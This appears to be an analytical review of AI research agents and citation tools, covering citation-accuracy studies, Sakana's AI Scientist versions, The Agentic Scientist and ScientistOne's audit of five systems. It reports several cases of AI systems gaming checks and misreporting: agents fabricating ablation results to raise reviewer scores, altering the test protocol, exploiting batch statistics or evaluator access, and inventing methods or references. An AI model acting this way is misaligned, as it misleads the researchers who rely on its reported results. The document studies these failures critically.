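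Models now usually search before they cite. Deep-research tools, such as ChatGPT Deep Research, run many web searches and write a long report with links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links from ten models and agents, mostly from 2024 and 2025. They counted a link as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. The share of invented links ranged from 3 to 13 percent, with OpenAI's deep-research agent at 3.5 percent and Google's at 13.3 percent.

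Letting three newer models call a link checker while answering eliminated most of their dead links, bringing the share below 1 percent for each model. This is a simple verification loop with an independent check, but it works only if the model acts on the result. The much smaller GPT-5 nano called the checker and then kept proposing links the checker had flagged.

By the summer of 2026, Al Kalbani and colleagues found no invented references in five searches by tools running on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, or in three written summaries. Two of the search reports did attach wrong titles to real articles. The team also excluded a sixth search, by Google's NotebookLM, because the tool had used the answer key, and that search listed one article that doesn't exist. The test covered a single narrow topic. Still, tools that search have gone from inventing a noticeable share of their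 sources to inventing very few. (Full-paper systems are a separate case, which comes up with ScientistOne.)

### Real sources, unsupported sentences

Citations have improved much less at supporting the sentences they are attached to. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write cited reports on 130 questions. For the leading models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to a relevant page, but the page supported the facts in only 39 to 77 percent of cases. The true figures may be somewhat better. A language model judged the citations, and the software assigned each one to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, including some that the source may not have been meant to support.

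More searching made the problem worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages. Users who request a more thorough report may therefore get less reliable citations.

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reached a similar overall result in *Verified Misguidance*, with a much larger sample. They collected answers to 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and had a model grade 761,495 citations. The model graded 30.6 percent as misrepresenting the source and 27.1 percent as relying on an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. It graded a further 5.1 percent as citing a page whose purpose clashed with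 the question, such as an advertisement used to answer a factual question.

These failures had little to do with one another. If they were independent, the share of citations that fail in all three ways would be

$$0.306 \times 0.271 \times 0.051 \approx 0.0042,$$

or 0.42 percent, and the measured share was also 0.42 percent. Some models even did well on one count and badly on another. GPT-5 relied on unsuitable sources in only 8.0 percent of its citations but misrepresented 42.3 percent, while Claude Haiku misrepresented 12.3 percent but chose unsuitable sources for 30.1 percent. Better checking of support would therefore leave the choice of sources largely as it is. Both studies used models that are now a generation or more old, so current rates may be lower.

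### Systematic reviews and missing papers

In a systematic review, researchers try to find every relevant study by a method fixed in advance, so missing one is an error. Al Kalbani and colleagues' 102 articles came from such a search, which makes it possible to count what the tools missed. The best tool found 42 of them, and all five together found 57.

Much of this was due to access. When the researchers logged in to their university library, OpenAI's Codex went from 42 articles to 82 and Claude Code from 15 to 79. But access may not explain everything. In *TaxoBench* (2026), a test built from expert surveys, the best agent found 21 percent of the papers the experts had cited, and three newer agents found at most 25 percent.

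Codex and Claude Code were better at quoting papers than at judging what they contribute. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools all 102 articles and asked for a table with a supporting quotation from each article. Every quotation from Codex and Claude Code matched the source word for word. But of the 84 articles that mention the Spanish plume only in passing, Codex listed 79 percent as substantial studies of it, and Claude Code listed 40 percent. A review built on such a table would greatly overstate how much research there is on the plume.

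Evidence on automated systematic reviews in medicine is mixed too. Al Kalbani and colleagues cite Lieberum and colleagues (2025), who examined 37 studies of language models in health reviews. Researchers called their own results promising in 54 percent of the studies, neutral in 24 percent and negative in 22 percent. *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* also describes mixed performance across the field, with models coming close to human accuracy at extracting structured facts but doing worse on tasks that require deep knowledge of the subject.

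### Is checking citations enough?

There is a good case that checking citations is enough for a literature review. A review reports what papers found, so anyone with access to those papers can check a sentence without a laboratory. Nearly every sentence is a citation claim, unlike the causal claim in the blood-pressure example from the first section, which needed a new trial. By this argument, a review is correct if every source exists and supports its sentence, and human authors often fall short of that standard.

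Some of a review's most important sentences describe the literature as a whole, for example by saying that most trials agree, that the evidence is weak or that a question remains open. No single source can confirm these claims, and a summary can also imply them by what it omits. A review can also be faithful to its sources and still be inaccurate. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) compared systems' output with high-quality Wikipedia articles, and the system that contradicted its own sources least often (2.94 percent) contradicted Wikipedia most often (24.69 percent).

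Beneventano and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no benchmark measures how systems handle contradictions between sources. They warn that a test which rewards coverage can reward "a polished erasure of genuine scientific conflict". That now needs some qualification:

- *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) includes a scheme for sorting conflicts between documents, with contradictory research results as one type.
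- *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) counts the identification of conflicts between sources among the skills it scores.
- *DRNOISE* (2026) adds one plausible document with a conflicting answer to a set of truthful records. Agents often accepted the easy answer without working through the records.
- *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) makes consistency across sources part of a report's score.

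DeepWeb-Bench and DRNoise are useful, but they rely on reference answers. An open dispute like the one over LEF1 may have no agreed answer, so a summary of it should be judged on whether it presents both findings and the weight of evidence behind each. Beneventano and colleagues still seem to be right on that narrower point.

Skarlinski and colleagues built ContraCrow to find contradictions in the literature automatically. It extracts the claims from a paper and uses PaperQA2 to look for conflicting evidence. In 93 biology papers, it found an average of 2.34 contradicted claims per paper, and experts who read its reasoning agreed with 70 percent of those they checked. When experts judged claims from the same passages without seeing its reasoning, they agreed with ContraCrow 60 percent of the time and with one another 76 percent. Skarlinski and colleagues suspect that ContraCrow is overconfident.

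Al Kalbani and colleagues came closest to testing how a finished review treats disagreement. They instructed the three tools not to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it. In the section on areas of agreement, all three still wrote with more confidence than the articles justified, and NotebookLM claimed "absolute consensus". Two experts who already knew the field well caught this when they read the summaries. One of them had led the human-written review of the same 102 articles.

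## Sakana's AI Scientist: complete machine-learning papers

The AI Scientist runs its own experiments, as long as they need only a computer, and writes them up as complete machine-learning papers. The Tokyo company Sakana AI built it with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia. The first version came out in 2024 and the second in 2025, and Clune and colleagues described both in *Nature* in March 2026. Version 1 starts from a template, a working program written by a person, while version 2 writes its own starting code.

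### From idea to finished paper

Both versions go through the same four phases:

1. The user names a research area and a model proposes ideas, each with a title, a hypothesis and an experimental plan. The ideas go into an archive, and the model sees the earlier ones when it proposes the next. A novelty filter then searches Semantic Scholar and discards ideas that look too close to published work.
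2. The system writes and runs the code for the experiments. Version 1 plans up to five experiments and runs them in order, with up to four attempts to repair each one if it crashes. Version 2 uses a tree search.
3. A model writes the paper in LaTeX from notes on the experiments. It searches for references in up to 20 rounds and writes a justification for each one it might cite. In version 2, a model that can read images also compares the figures with their captions.
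4. The Automated Reviewer, a separate program built on OpenAI's o4-mini, scores the finished paper.

Each node in the tree search is one attempt at an experiment, with a plan, a script, results and plots. Claude Sonnet 4 writes the plan and the script, and the software runs the script. If the script crashes, the software marks the node as buggy. If it runs, GPT-4o checks the plots, and a fault such as a missing legend also makes the node buggy.

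The system then chooses several nodes to build on. With a fixed probability it takes a buggy one and tries to repair it. Otherwise GPT-4o picks the working node that looks most promising, judging by its metrics, the course of training and the plots, and Claude writes a refined version. The search has four stages:

| Stage | Aim | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary investigation | A working prototype | The code runs without errors |
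| Hyperparameter tuning | Good settings, such as the learning rate | Training has stabilised and the code runs on at least two datasets |
| Research agenda | The main experiments | The computing budget runs out |
| Ablation studies | Finding out which components matter | The computing budget runs out |

After each stage, a model compares the nodes and passes the best one to the next stage. The system repeats experiments with different random seeds so the paper can report an average and a spread. A complete run takes anywhere from several to more than 15 hours.

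No rule for ending a stage requires evidence that the experiment tests the hypothesis. According to the paper's supplement, the code must also beat a baseline before the tuning stage can end. But Clune and colleagues say the model itself defines the metrics for this comparison, just after it comes up with the idea.

The notes passed between stages can also be too favourable. In one example from the supplement, the system tests a method meant to stop an image classifier from relying on colour. The key measure is the classifier's accuracy on its worst combination of digit and colour. The notes after the first stage list values of 0.70, 0.95 and 0.96 from three nodes. They describe even the 0.70 as a "significant improvement", although the list includes no figure for ordinary training to compare it with.

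### Which checks steer the work

Most of the checks in this pipeline are verification loops, but only the simplest of them are independent of a model's judgement.

| Check | Role | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | Steers: removes ideas | A model, after reading search results |
| Running the code | Steers: sends crashes to debugging | The Python interpreter |
| Comments on code and plots | Steers: guides repairs and refinements | Models |
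| Choice of the best node | Steers: decides which experiments continue | A model |
| Revision of the draft | Steers: changes text and figures | Models, plus a program that finds LaTeX errors |
| Automated Reviewer | Grades the finished paper | A model |
| Workshop referees | Graded three papers | People |

Ding and colleagues class the signals that drive both versions as mechanical, a category that includes internal metrics and benchmark scores. That seems generous, because the interpreter shows whether a script runs and what number it prints, but models choose what the number should measure and assess whether the result is promising.

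The novelty filter's instructions bias it towards calling ideas novel. They tell the model to label an idea novel if, after enough searching, it has found no paper with significant overlap, so a poor search can let an old idea through. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, found this problem in version 1, where the filter labelled all twelve of their test ideas novel. These included micro-batching, a well-known training technique, and e-fold cross-validation, although Semantic Scholar lists papers on it under that exact name.

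### The workshop test

The team submitted three papers by version 2 to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' consent, to see how human referees would judge them. The workshop, called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, welcomes negative results. Its referees reviewed 43 papers in all and knew that some came from an AI system, but not which ones.

One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and their average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The paper reported a failed attempt to help neural networks cope with new combinations of familiar parts by adding a penalty during training. The other two papers, on mislabelled training data and on detecting crop pests, did not reach the threshold.

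The team withdrew its papers, as it had decided beforehand to do whatever the outcome. The organisers told the team that they would very likely have accepted the successful paper. However, Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) notes that the organisers skipped the final meta-review because of the withdrawal, and that they could in theory have rejected the paper at that stage.

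Nobody edited the papers, but team members picked the most promising outputs at every stage. They chose the final three based on whether the idea fitted the workshop, whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and whether the formatting was right. Clune and colleagues argue that without this filtering the system would have produced the same papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. That is true, but a user would then have to find the good papers among the rest. People also checked that the code implemented the idea, which the system can check only through a model's assessment. The test therefore shows what the system can produce with expert selection, but not how good its typical paper is.

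The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent for the main conference. At that rate, three typical submissions would lead to about two acceptances, and the system had one. Three papers are too few to say much either way. Even if each had only a 30 percent chance, the probability that at least one would succeed is

$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66.$$

The team also reviewed the three papers itself and judged that one was good enough for the workshop and none for the main conference. It found mistakes, including a citation that credited the LSTM, a type of neural network, to a 2016 work by Goodfellow instead of to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who introduced it in 1997.

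### How reliable is the Automated Reviewer?

Human referees can't read every paper such a system produces, so the team uses the Automated Reviewer to compare base models and settings. The program writes five reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. In a further call, the model acts as area chair and combines the reviews into a decision. According to Sakana AI, the Automated Reviewer "matches human performance".

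This claim rests on a comparison with conference decisions. The team ran the program on ICLR papers, including papers from 2025 that o4-mini could not have seen in training. The human figures measure how well two separate committees agreed in a 2021 experiment, when NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to both.

| Measure | Human committees | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers |
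|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| False positive rate | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| False negative rate | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of rejected papers that the reviewer would have accepted. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of accepted papers that it would have rejected. Balanced accuracy gives the two equal weight:

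$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{(1-\text{FPR}) + (1-\text{FNR})}{2}$$

For the human committees this is (0.83 + 0.48)/2, and for the Automated Reviewer on the 2025 papers it is (0.48 + 0.83)/2. Both equal 0.655 because the error rates are swapped. Human committees reject about half of the papers that the other committee would accept, while the Automated Reviewer accepts about half of the papers that the conference rejected. The Automated Reviewer's error is much worse for someone who wants to know whether an AI-written paper is good.

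How much worse depends on how many good papers there are. Suppose that a system writes 1,000 papers, of which 100 merit acceptance. At its 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer accepts 83 of those 100 and 468 of the other 900. The share of its acceptances that are correct is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.83}{0.1 \times 0.83 + 0.9 \times 0.52} = \frac{0.083}{0.551} \approx 0.15.$$

So about 15 percent of the papers the Automated Reviewer accepts merit acceptance, compared with 10 percent of all the papers it reviews. The reported margin of error on the false positive rate, ±0.10, puts the result between about 13 and 18 percent. A human committee with the error rates in the table would accept only 201 papers, and about 24 percent of those would merit acceptance. Only 17 of the 449 papers the Automated Reviewer rejects, or about 4 percent, merit acceptance, so it is better at discarding weak papers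 than at identifying good ones.

The Automated Reviewer's F1 score is higher than the human committees', but this seems to be mostly because its test set had a larger share of good papers. F1 combines the share of good papers a reviewer accepts with the share of its acceptances that are correct, and it rises with the share of good papers in the test set. The conference had accepted 44 percent of the 2025 papers in the test, and even random decisions scored 0.48 on them, almost as high as the human committees' 0.49 in the NeurIPS experiment. The human figures correspond to an acceptance rate of about 26 percent in that experiment. With that mix of papers, the Automated Reviewer's score would fall to about 0.50.

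All these figures measure agreement with conference decisions, so a paper that "merits acceptance" in the calculation is one that the conference would accept, but its claims may not be true. Conferences reject some sound papers for lack of space, and their referees rarely rerun the code. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three newer models' judgments with human decisions on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. The models could broadly tell accepted papers from rejected ones, but could not tell papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters. The study also warns against treating either kind of decision as a measure of scientific quality.

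*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested whether the faults that AI reviewers report are real, using astrophysics and machine-learning papers to which the researchers had added no errors. For most systems, a panel judged fewer than 10 percent of the reported faults to be clearly false. This is encouraging, although a reviewer that raises few false alarms can still miss serious faults.

### What happened when outsiders ran version 1

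Beel and colleagues asked version 1 to research recommender systems that use less energy. They had to supply a template, a small dataset of film ratings and two of the twelve ideas. Five of the twelve experiments failed because the system couldn't fix its own code. The other seven became papers, and four of those contained wrong or invented numbers.

Code that ran was not necessarily correct. In one experiment, the system set out to compare four settings of e-fold cross-validation, a way of estimating how well a model performs that needs less computation than the standard method. But it left the setting at 2 throughout and never reran the standard method for comparison. The paper presented e-fold cross-validation as more accurate, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible by design. In another paper, the evidence for an energy-saving algorithm included a drop in training time from 116 to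 115 seconds, although memory use rose.

The papers also looked careless. They cited a median of five works, most of them old, and one still contained the placeholder "Conclusions Here". But each paper cost only about $6 in model fees and took three and a half hours of a person's time, so a lab could produce many of them.

Version 1's own reviewer rejected all seven papers. Some of its objections were fair, such as that a single small dataset was not enough. But it missed the worst problems, which were flawed experiments and missing sections, and its verdicts would still count as correct in a comparison with human decisions. It was also much stricter than the later Automated Reviewer. It rejected nine of ten human-written papers, although a conference had accepted five of them. The early reviewer ran on GPT-4o, which suggests that the balance between wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting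 papers depends heavily on the base model and would need measuring again whenever the model changes.

This test was small, with one topic, one dataset and a model from May 2024. A bachelor's student set it up, and an experienced researcher might have written a better template. A current model would crash less often, but the e-fold experiment didn't crash. Version 2 has similar problems. *ScientistOne* (2026) reports that an audit could reproduce the claimed score for only 5 of 12 Version 2 papers.

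### Errors that raised the score

*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system based on version 2 but with a narrower task. A person gives it a published paper and its code. The system looks for a weakness, tries improvements until one beats the original, and writes a new paper. It uses Claude Code, which can work on projects with many files, whereas both versions of The AI Scientist handled only single-file programs.

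DeepReviewer, a language model trained to referee papers, gave the three papers the team selected from the narrower task an average score of 5.75 out of 10, compared with 3.30 for ten papers by version 1 and 2.75 for three by version 2.

The team then compared its three papers with the code and the results. It found no invented references and no methods that leaked test data. But it did find citations that didn't fit their context, unclear descriptions of the method and claims that the figures didn't support. Some passages described additional experiments that the system had never run, although the writing agent had explicit instructions not to do this. Most of these passages were in the ablations and analyses, where a referee is less likely to notice a problem than in the main results.

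Earlier in the project, an AI reviewer's comments had clearly prompted some of the fabricated results. When the reviewer commented that a draft needed more ablation studies, the writing agent often made them up, and the review score rose. Because of this risk, PaperOrchestra's developers made their refinement agent ignore requests for new experiments. Miyai and colleagues kept using the reviewer's feedback, but they prohibited the writing agent from making up results and gave it well-organised summaries of the real ones. The summaries helped more than the prohibition but did not stop the fabrication completely.

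For one of the three source papers, DeepReviewer scored two other drafts above the one the team selected, at 6.25 and 6.50 against 6.00, even though the team found more false numbers and claims in those two. Clune and colleagues found that the Automated Reviewer's scores for The AI Scientist's papers rise with newer base models and with more experiments per paper, which Sakana AI calls a "clear scaling law". The DeepReviewer result complicates this finding. Better models probably write better papers, but a reviewer that sees only the text would also give higher scores to a model that got better at filling gaps convincingly.

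Checks that run the code can also mislead. One of the three source papers is about detecting images that belong to none of a set of known classes. By convention, the test program processes images in batches, each containing either only known classes or only unknown ones. The coding agent repeatedly wrote methods that adjusted the scores using each batch's average. That average reflects which kind of batch it is, which the method couldn't learn this way if the images were mixed together. The code runs and every number in the paper can match its output file, but the gain in accuracy is false. Miyai and colleagues say that an expert would spot this immediately, and they expect the problem to persist as coding agents improve.

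### The Agentic Scientist: checks at every stage

Sakana's successor system, The Agentic Scientist (October 2026), has checks aimed at many of these faults.

The checks start before the system searches for a better method. Each task needs a program that scores every candidate during the search, and it can have a second that evaluates only the final choice. When the system drafts the task itself, a model must confirm that the two programs are independent and use different data. This addresses the leak that Luo and colleagues found in version 2, where test scores influenced the choice of experiments. The system still fails to draft some larger tasks, and people prepared the five tasks in the main evaluation by hand.

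During the search, one agent proposes an idea and another carries it out. The first can read earlier results but can't run anything. It must write a falsifiable hypothesis, a plan and a rubric. The second agent edits the code and tests it against both the scoring program and the rubric. But a program that runs correctly and gets a higher score becomes the new best program even if it doesn't satisfy the whole rubric.

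The writing agent has to link the paper's claims to their sources in the results, much as data-to-paper does, and software checks the links. In every round of revision, a separate agent also compares the numbers and conclusions with the data and sends any mismatch back for correction. It should now be much harder for a paper to report an ablation study that never took place, because the study would have no results to link to.

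Ha and colleagues also report a failure that passed the checks. The task was to improve how a small language model learns to solve mathematics problems. In two of three runs with one coding agent, some programs changed how the model was tested. They graded the most common of several answers instead of a single answer, which raises the measured accuracy without improving the training. Neither the scoring program nor the rubric flagged the change, because nobody had specified that the test must stay the same. The team found it only by auditing the programs by hand. A new line in the rubric would catch this trick, but somebody has to anticipate each such trick. Ha and colleagues conclude that people should still inspect results that pass.

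The evidence is much better where the test stayed fixed. On the same task, runs with Claude Code raised accuracy from 47.8 percent to as much as 68.0 percent on problems the search had not used. This gain shows whether the method works, but it is little evidence of originality, because most of it came from combining known techniques.

The quality of the papers is harder to judge, because the only measure covering all 70 papers the system wrote for the main evaluation is the score from the Automated Reviewer, still running on o4-mini. Scores tended to be higher when the method in the paper performed better (a correlation of 0.44), so they don't depend only on style. But each paper reports its own results, and the reviewer may simply be responding to impressive numbers. Ha and colleagues present the score only as a stand-in for how referees might see a paper, and don't claim that it shows the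 paper is correct.

Outside referees have reviewed one paper from the project, which the artificial life conference ALIFE 2026 accepted as a talk. Its three referees recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject. The conference set a higher bar than the 2025 workshop, but people were much more involved in the paper. Researchers chose the topic, set the rules for a valid method and prepared some of the experiments. Before submission, they checked the code and every reference, added statistical analyses and removed citations that didn't support the text. They inserted 664 words, equal to 17.5 percent of the generated manuscript, and deleted 405. The system had written that the new method "significantly exceeds" the standard one, but the results were about equal, so the researchers changed the wording to "performs on par with".

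## ScientistOne and its audit of five systems

Google introduced ScientistOne in May 2026, several months before Sakana's Agentic Scientist, and built it around links between claims and their sources. The system also runs its own experiments and writes complete papers. The paper *ScientistOne* describes the system and an audit of 75 papers, 15 by ScientistOne and 60 by four rival systems. The audit compares each paper with the code, scores and references behind it.

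### Chain-of-Evidence

The developers call their standard Chain-of-Evidence. Every claim must trace back through a recorded chain to a source, and the right source depends on the type of claim:

- A citation claim, such as "Smith et al. showed X", needs a real publication whose content fits the description.
- A numerical claim needs a recorded output, such as a line in an experiment's log.
- A methodological claim, such as "we use a three-layer network", needs code that does this.
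- A conclusion claim, such as "our method beats the baseline by 5 percent", needs other claims from which it follows.

As with the links in data-to-paper, a complete chain doesn't make a claim true.

### How ScientistOne writes a paper

The system starts from a task, an evaluator (a program that scores solutions) and two to four relevant papers.

1. Literature. The system follows citations from the starting papers through Semantic Scholar and collects 2,000 to 5,000 candidates. A model narrows these to about 500, and agents read up to 100 of them in full. Their notes become a brief with known results, an experimental plan and 25 to 40 references.
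2. Search. The system develops five approaches in parallel. In each of five rounds, an agent writes code for every approach, and the evaluator scores up to four versions. The two best approaches survive, and new ideas derived from them replace the other three. At the end, a selector discards solutions that seem to break the task's rules, picks the highest scorer and runs ablations on it.
3. Claims before prose. A model writes an outline in which every factual claim carries an evidence tag, which points to a log line, a score file, a reference or an ablation. Software confirms that each tagged item exists and that the headline score is the evaluator's. A model then looks for contradictions and exaggeration, and another call to the model corrects the outline.
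4. Drafting. A model turns the outline into LaTeX, one section at a time, and keeps tagging its sentences.
5. Verification. The Claim Verifier sends each type of claim to a different check.

| Claim | What the Claim Verifier compares it with | How a wrong claim can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | The tagged log line and three lines either side, an ablation result or a baseline from the brief | A neighbouring number happens to match |
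| Citation | The bibliography, then the cited paper's abstract, which a model reads | The abstract fits but the body of the paper does not |
| Methodological | The wording of the tagged part of the log | The log misdescribes the code |
| Conclusion | Nothing specific, although a model has looked for exaggeration in the outline | The numbers are right but the conclusion does not follow |

The software drops claims that have no source, and a model rewrites the sentences that failed. The system then strips all the tags from the finished paper. Readers can't click from a number to the code, as readers of data-to-paper's papers can, and need the system's own records to follow the chain.

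The developers used those records to check 639 numerical claims in ScientistOne's 15 papers. All but 12 matched their log lines to within 5 percent, and most of the 12 were false alarms, such as the "80GB" in the name of a graphics card. That tolerance is loose for these tasks. In one of them, ScientistOne cut a data-transfer cost to 618.08, only 1.3 percent below the 626.24 of a human expert's solution, so a paper could report either number and pass this check. The headline score gets a stricter check in step 3.

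The lack of a dedicated check on conclusions matters more. For example, the developers' own paper states that all the systems "match or exceed the human expert baseline on all five tasks", which is wrong even if every number in its results table is correct. The table lists AI-Researcher's cost on the data-transfer task as 734.28, much worse than the expert's, and shows that AutoResearchClaw fell short on two tasks.

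### Four checks on 75 papers

The audit used five tasks from ADRS, a benchmark of research in computer systems: placing language models on graphics processors (Prism), sending data cheaply between clouds (Cloudcast), balancing the load within a large model (EPLB), arranging tables so that a model can reuse earlier computation (LLM-SQL), and scheduling database transactions (TXN). Each system attempted each task three times.

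One rival was version 2 of The AI Scientist. AutoResearchClaw works through 23 fixed stages. DeepScientist is a single agent that runs on OpenAI's Codex, with separate instructions for coding and writing. AI-Researcher divides the literature survey, the code and the writing among specialised agents.

The audit asks four things about each paper:

- Does the score reproduce? A model finds the headline score in the paper, and software reruns the submitted code on the official evaluator. The two may differ by $\max(1\%,\ 3\sigma/|\bar{s}|)$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average of five runs and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation.
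- Does the code break the rules? A model looks for tricks such as answers written into the code in advance. It judges each paper five times, and the majority decides.
- Do the references exist? Software looks up every entry in several databases, and a model examines the near misses.
- Does the method match the code? A model reads both and judges whether they describe the same algorithm, again by majority vote. Leaving out details is acceptable.

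The score and reference checks rely mainly on evidence other than a model's judgement, while the other two checks depend on a model's reading of the code. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes a later auditor, ReAgent, which also runs the code when it compares a paper's claims with its repository.

| System | Scores reproduced | Papers that broke the rules | Hallucinated references | Methods that matched the code |
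|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The first column leaves out the EPLB papers because the EPLB score includes running time, which varies between machines. Another abstract of the same work, *Scientist One*, gives a total of 60 papers from four systems.

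### Why the papers failed

Four of the seven failed scores for The AI Scientist came from a mix-up between runs. Its writing model receives summaries of every stage of the search and sometimes reports a score from a different run than the submitted code. One Prism paper reported a score of 25.39 from an ablation, but the submitted code scored 22.79. A mix-up can also make the system look worse, as in another paper where the reported score was 4.7 percent too low.

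This fault seems common. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines nine research agents and finds that most of their unsupported numbers are real values attached to the wrong run, metric or experiment. Checking only that a number appears somewhere in the agent's files would therefore catch almost none of these errors. ScientistOne's tags are a better safeguard because each points to a particular line, although the three-line margin on either side weakens them a little.

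AutoResearchClaw generates its code in stages 10 to 13 and writes the paper in stages 16 to 23. The writing agent receives information about the experiments but not the solver's logic, so it makes up a method to go with the results. One of its papers presents a transaction scheduler called STAR and reports a score of 3,311. The code averaged 3,214 when the auditors reran it, close to the reported score, but it contains none of STAR's three main mechanisms. Another AutoResearchClaw paper reports a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1 because the system had substituted its own measure.

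DeepScientist's hallucinated references have a simpler cause, which is that the agent wrote every reference from memory. Its instructions tell it to look up citations in scholarly databases, and the tools were available, but according to the logs it never used them in any of the 15 runs. AI-Researcher also wrote its references from memory and had the second-highest rate of hallucinated references. AutoResearchClaw's three hallucinated references are one entry repeated in three papers. The entry comes from a reference list included with the software, which gives a real paper the wrong title.

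AI-Researcher's one rule violation was on LLM-SQL, where its code moved values between columns within each row, which raised the score but scrambled the data. DeepScientist and ScientistOne each submitted a program with the same exploit, but only two of the five judgements flagged DeepScientist's and only one flagged ScientistOne's, so neither counts as a violation in the results table. ScientistOne's selector had already filtered out solutions that appeared to break the rules, but this program got past both the filter and the majority vote. ScientistOne's zero therefore means only that the vote flagged none of its submitted programs.

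Longer searches lead to more gaming of the score. On LLM-SQL, an auditor flagged almost none of ScientistOne's candidate solutions for gaming with a budget of 100 evaluations, but about 50 percent with 200 and 70 percent with 500. Trying more approaches, with few evaluations of each, led to less gaming than refining the same approaches for longer.

Only one ScientistOne paper failed the method check. It described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was an ordinary routing program that never called a model. Google's public summary, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), gives this phrase as an example of what rival systems wrote. The full paper attributes the phrase to ScientistOne in the main text and to AI-Researcher in the appendix, so it is unclear whether both systems used it.

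### Is the comparison fair?

The developers took several steps to make the comparison fair. All five systems ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with three seeds per task. The rival systems were allowed up to 20 solver iterations, nearly seven times AutoResearchClaw's default. The developers repeated runs that crashed from technical problems such as timeouts, but never to get a better score. People also checked every failed score, rule violation and hallucinated reference and removed the false alarms. However, they checked only a sample of the method judgements and did not search systematically for errors the audit had missed.

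The findings call for caution mainly because ScientistOne's developers designed the audit, and it tests the properties they had built their system to have. This arrangement is common. *AutoResearch* (2026) also introduces a system and audits it against four others, including The AI Scientist and AutoResearchClaw. It doesn't make the findings wrong, but somebody else might have chosen checks on which ScientistOne does worse, such as whether its conclusions follow. The comparison may also be hard to repeat, because Google has announced no open implementation, according to a directory entry for *ScientistOne*.

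Gemini models also judged papers that a Gemini model had written. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes an audit that does not run if its model and the system's come from the same vendor. In the ScientistOne audit, all five systems shared the same base model, so using Gemini judges doesn't obviously favour one of them, but the judges may have missed errors that a different model would catch. The choice of judge can also greatly affect how many papers pass. In *Beyond fabrication*, a second judge ranked groups of agents in the same order as the first but passed twice as many submissions.

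None of the competing systems had been built for these tasks. DeepScientist needed only new prompts and AutoResearchClaw needed two small patches, but the team changed or added 16 source files for The AI Scientist and patched 19 files for AI-Researcher. The AI Scientist is designed for machine-learning research, and most of its first runs trained neural networks instead of solving the problem, so the team rewrote the goals of all four search stages.

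These changes probably caused many of The AI Scientist's failures:

- The team added the official evaluator to the starting code. In all ten papers that broke the rules, the agent had copied this pattern and called the evaluator itself to tune its solution.
- The team also added its own selector, which chose the code with the highest score. The papers describe the run that The AI Scientist's own selector had chosen. The two algorithms differed in all 15 runs, and the team did not regenerate the papers.

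The developers therefore advise against comparing The AI Scientist with the others on rule-breaking or on the match between method and code. They consider its score results valid, but these are open to some doubt too. In two of the seven failures, the solver skipped its tuning step during the rerun because of a setting whose name suggests that it belongs to the evaluation code the team had added. The Prism example is also puzzling, because the new selector should have chosen the run that scored 25.39 if it took the highest score from any stage, as the appendix says.

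Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs failed the score check because they crashed in the rerun. They depended on helper files that the audit had not copied. A reader who received only the submitted program would have the same problem, but these crashes do not show that the scores were made up.

The findings about AutoResearchClaw's writing agent and DeepScientist's references are more convincing. AutoResearchClaw's structure explains its errors, and DeepScientist's logs show what caused its errors. Neither explanation depends on how the team adapted the systems.

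### Why 12 out of 12 is not a win

ScientistOne reproduced 12 of 12 scores and DeepScientist 11 of 12, a difference of one paper. If the two systems were equally reliable, that one failure would be equally likely to come from either, so ScientistOne would come out ahead half the time.

A perfect result on 12 papers doesn't show that the scores always reproduce, either. A system that failed 22 percent of the time would still get through 12 papers without a failure about once in 20 attempts:

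$$0.78^{12} \approx 0.05$$

Even the lead over AI-Researcher, which reproduced 9 of 12, is uncertain. If the two were equally reliable, all three failures would fall on AI-Researcher about 11 percent of the time:

$$\binom{12}{3} \Big/ \binom{24}{3} = \frac{220}{2024} \approx 0.11$$

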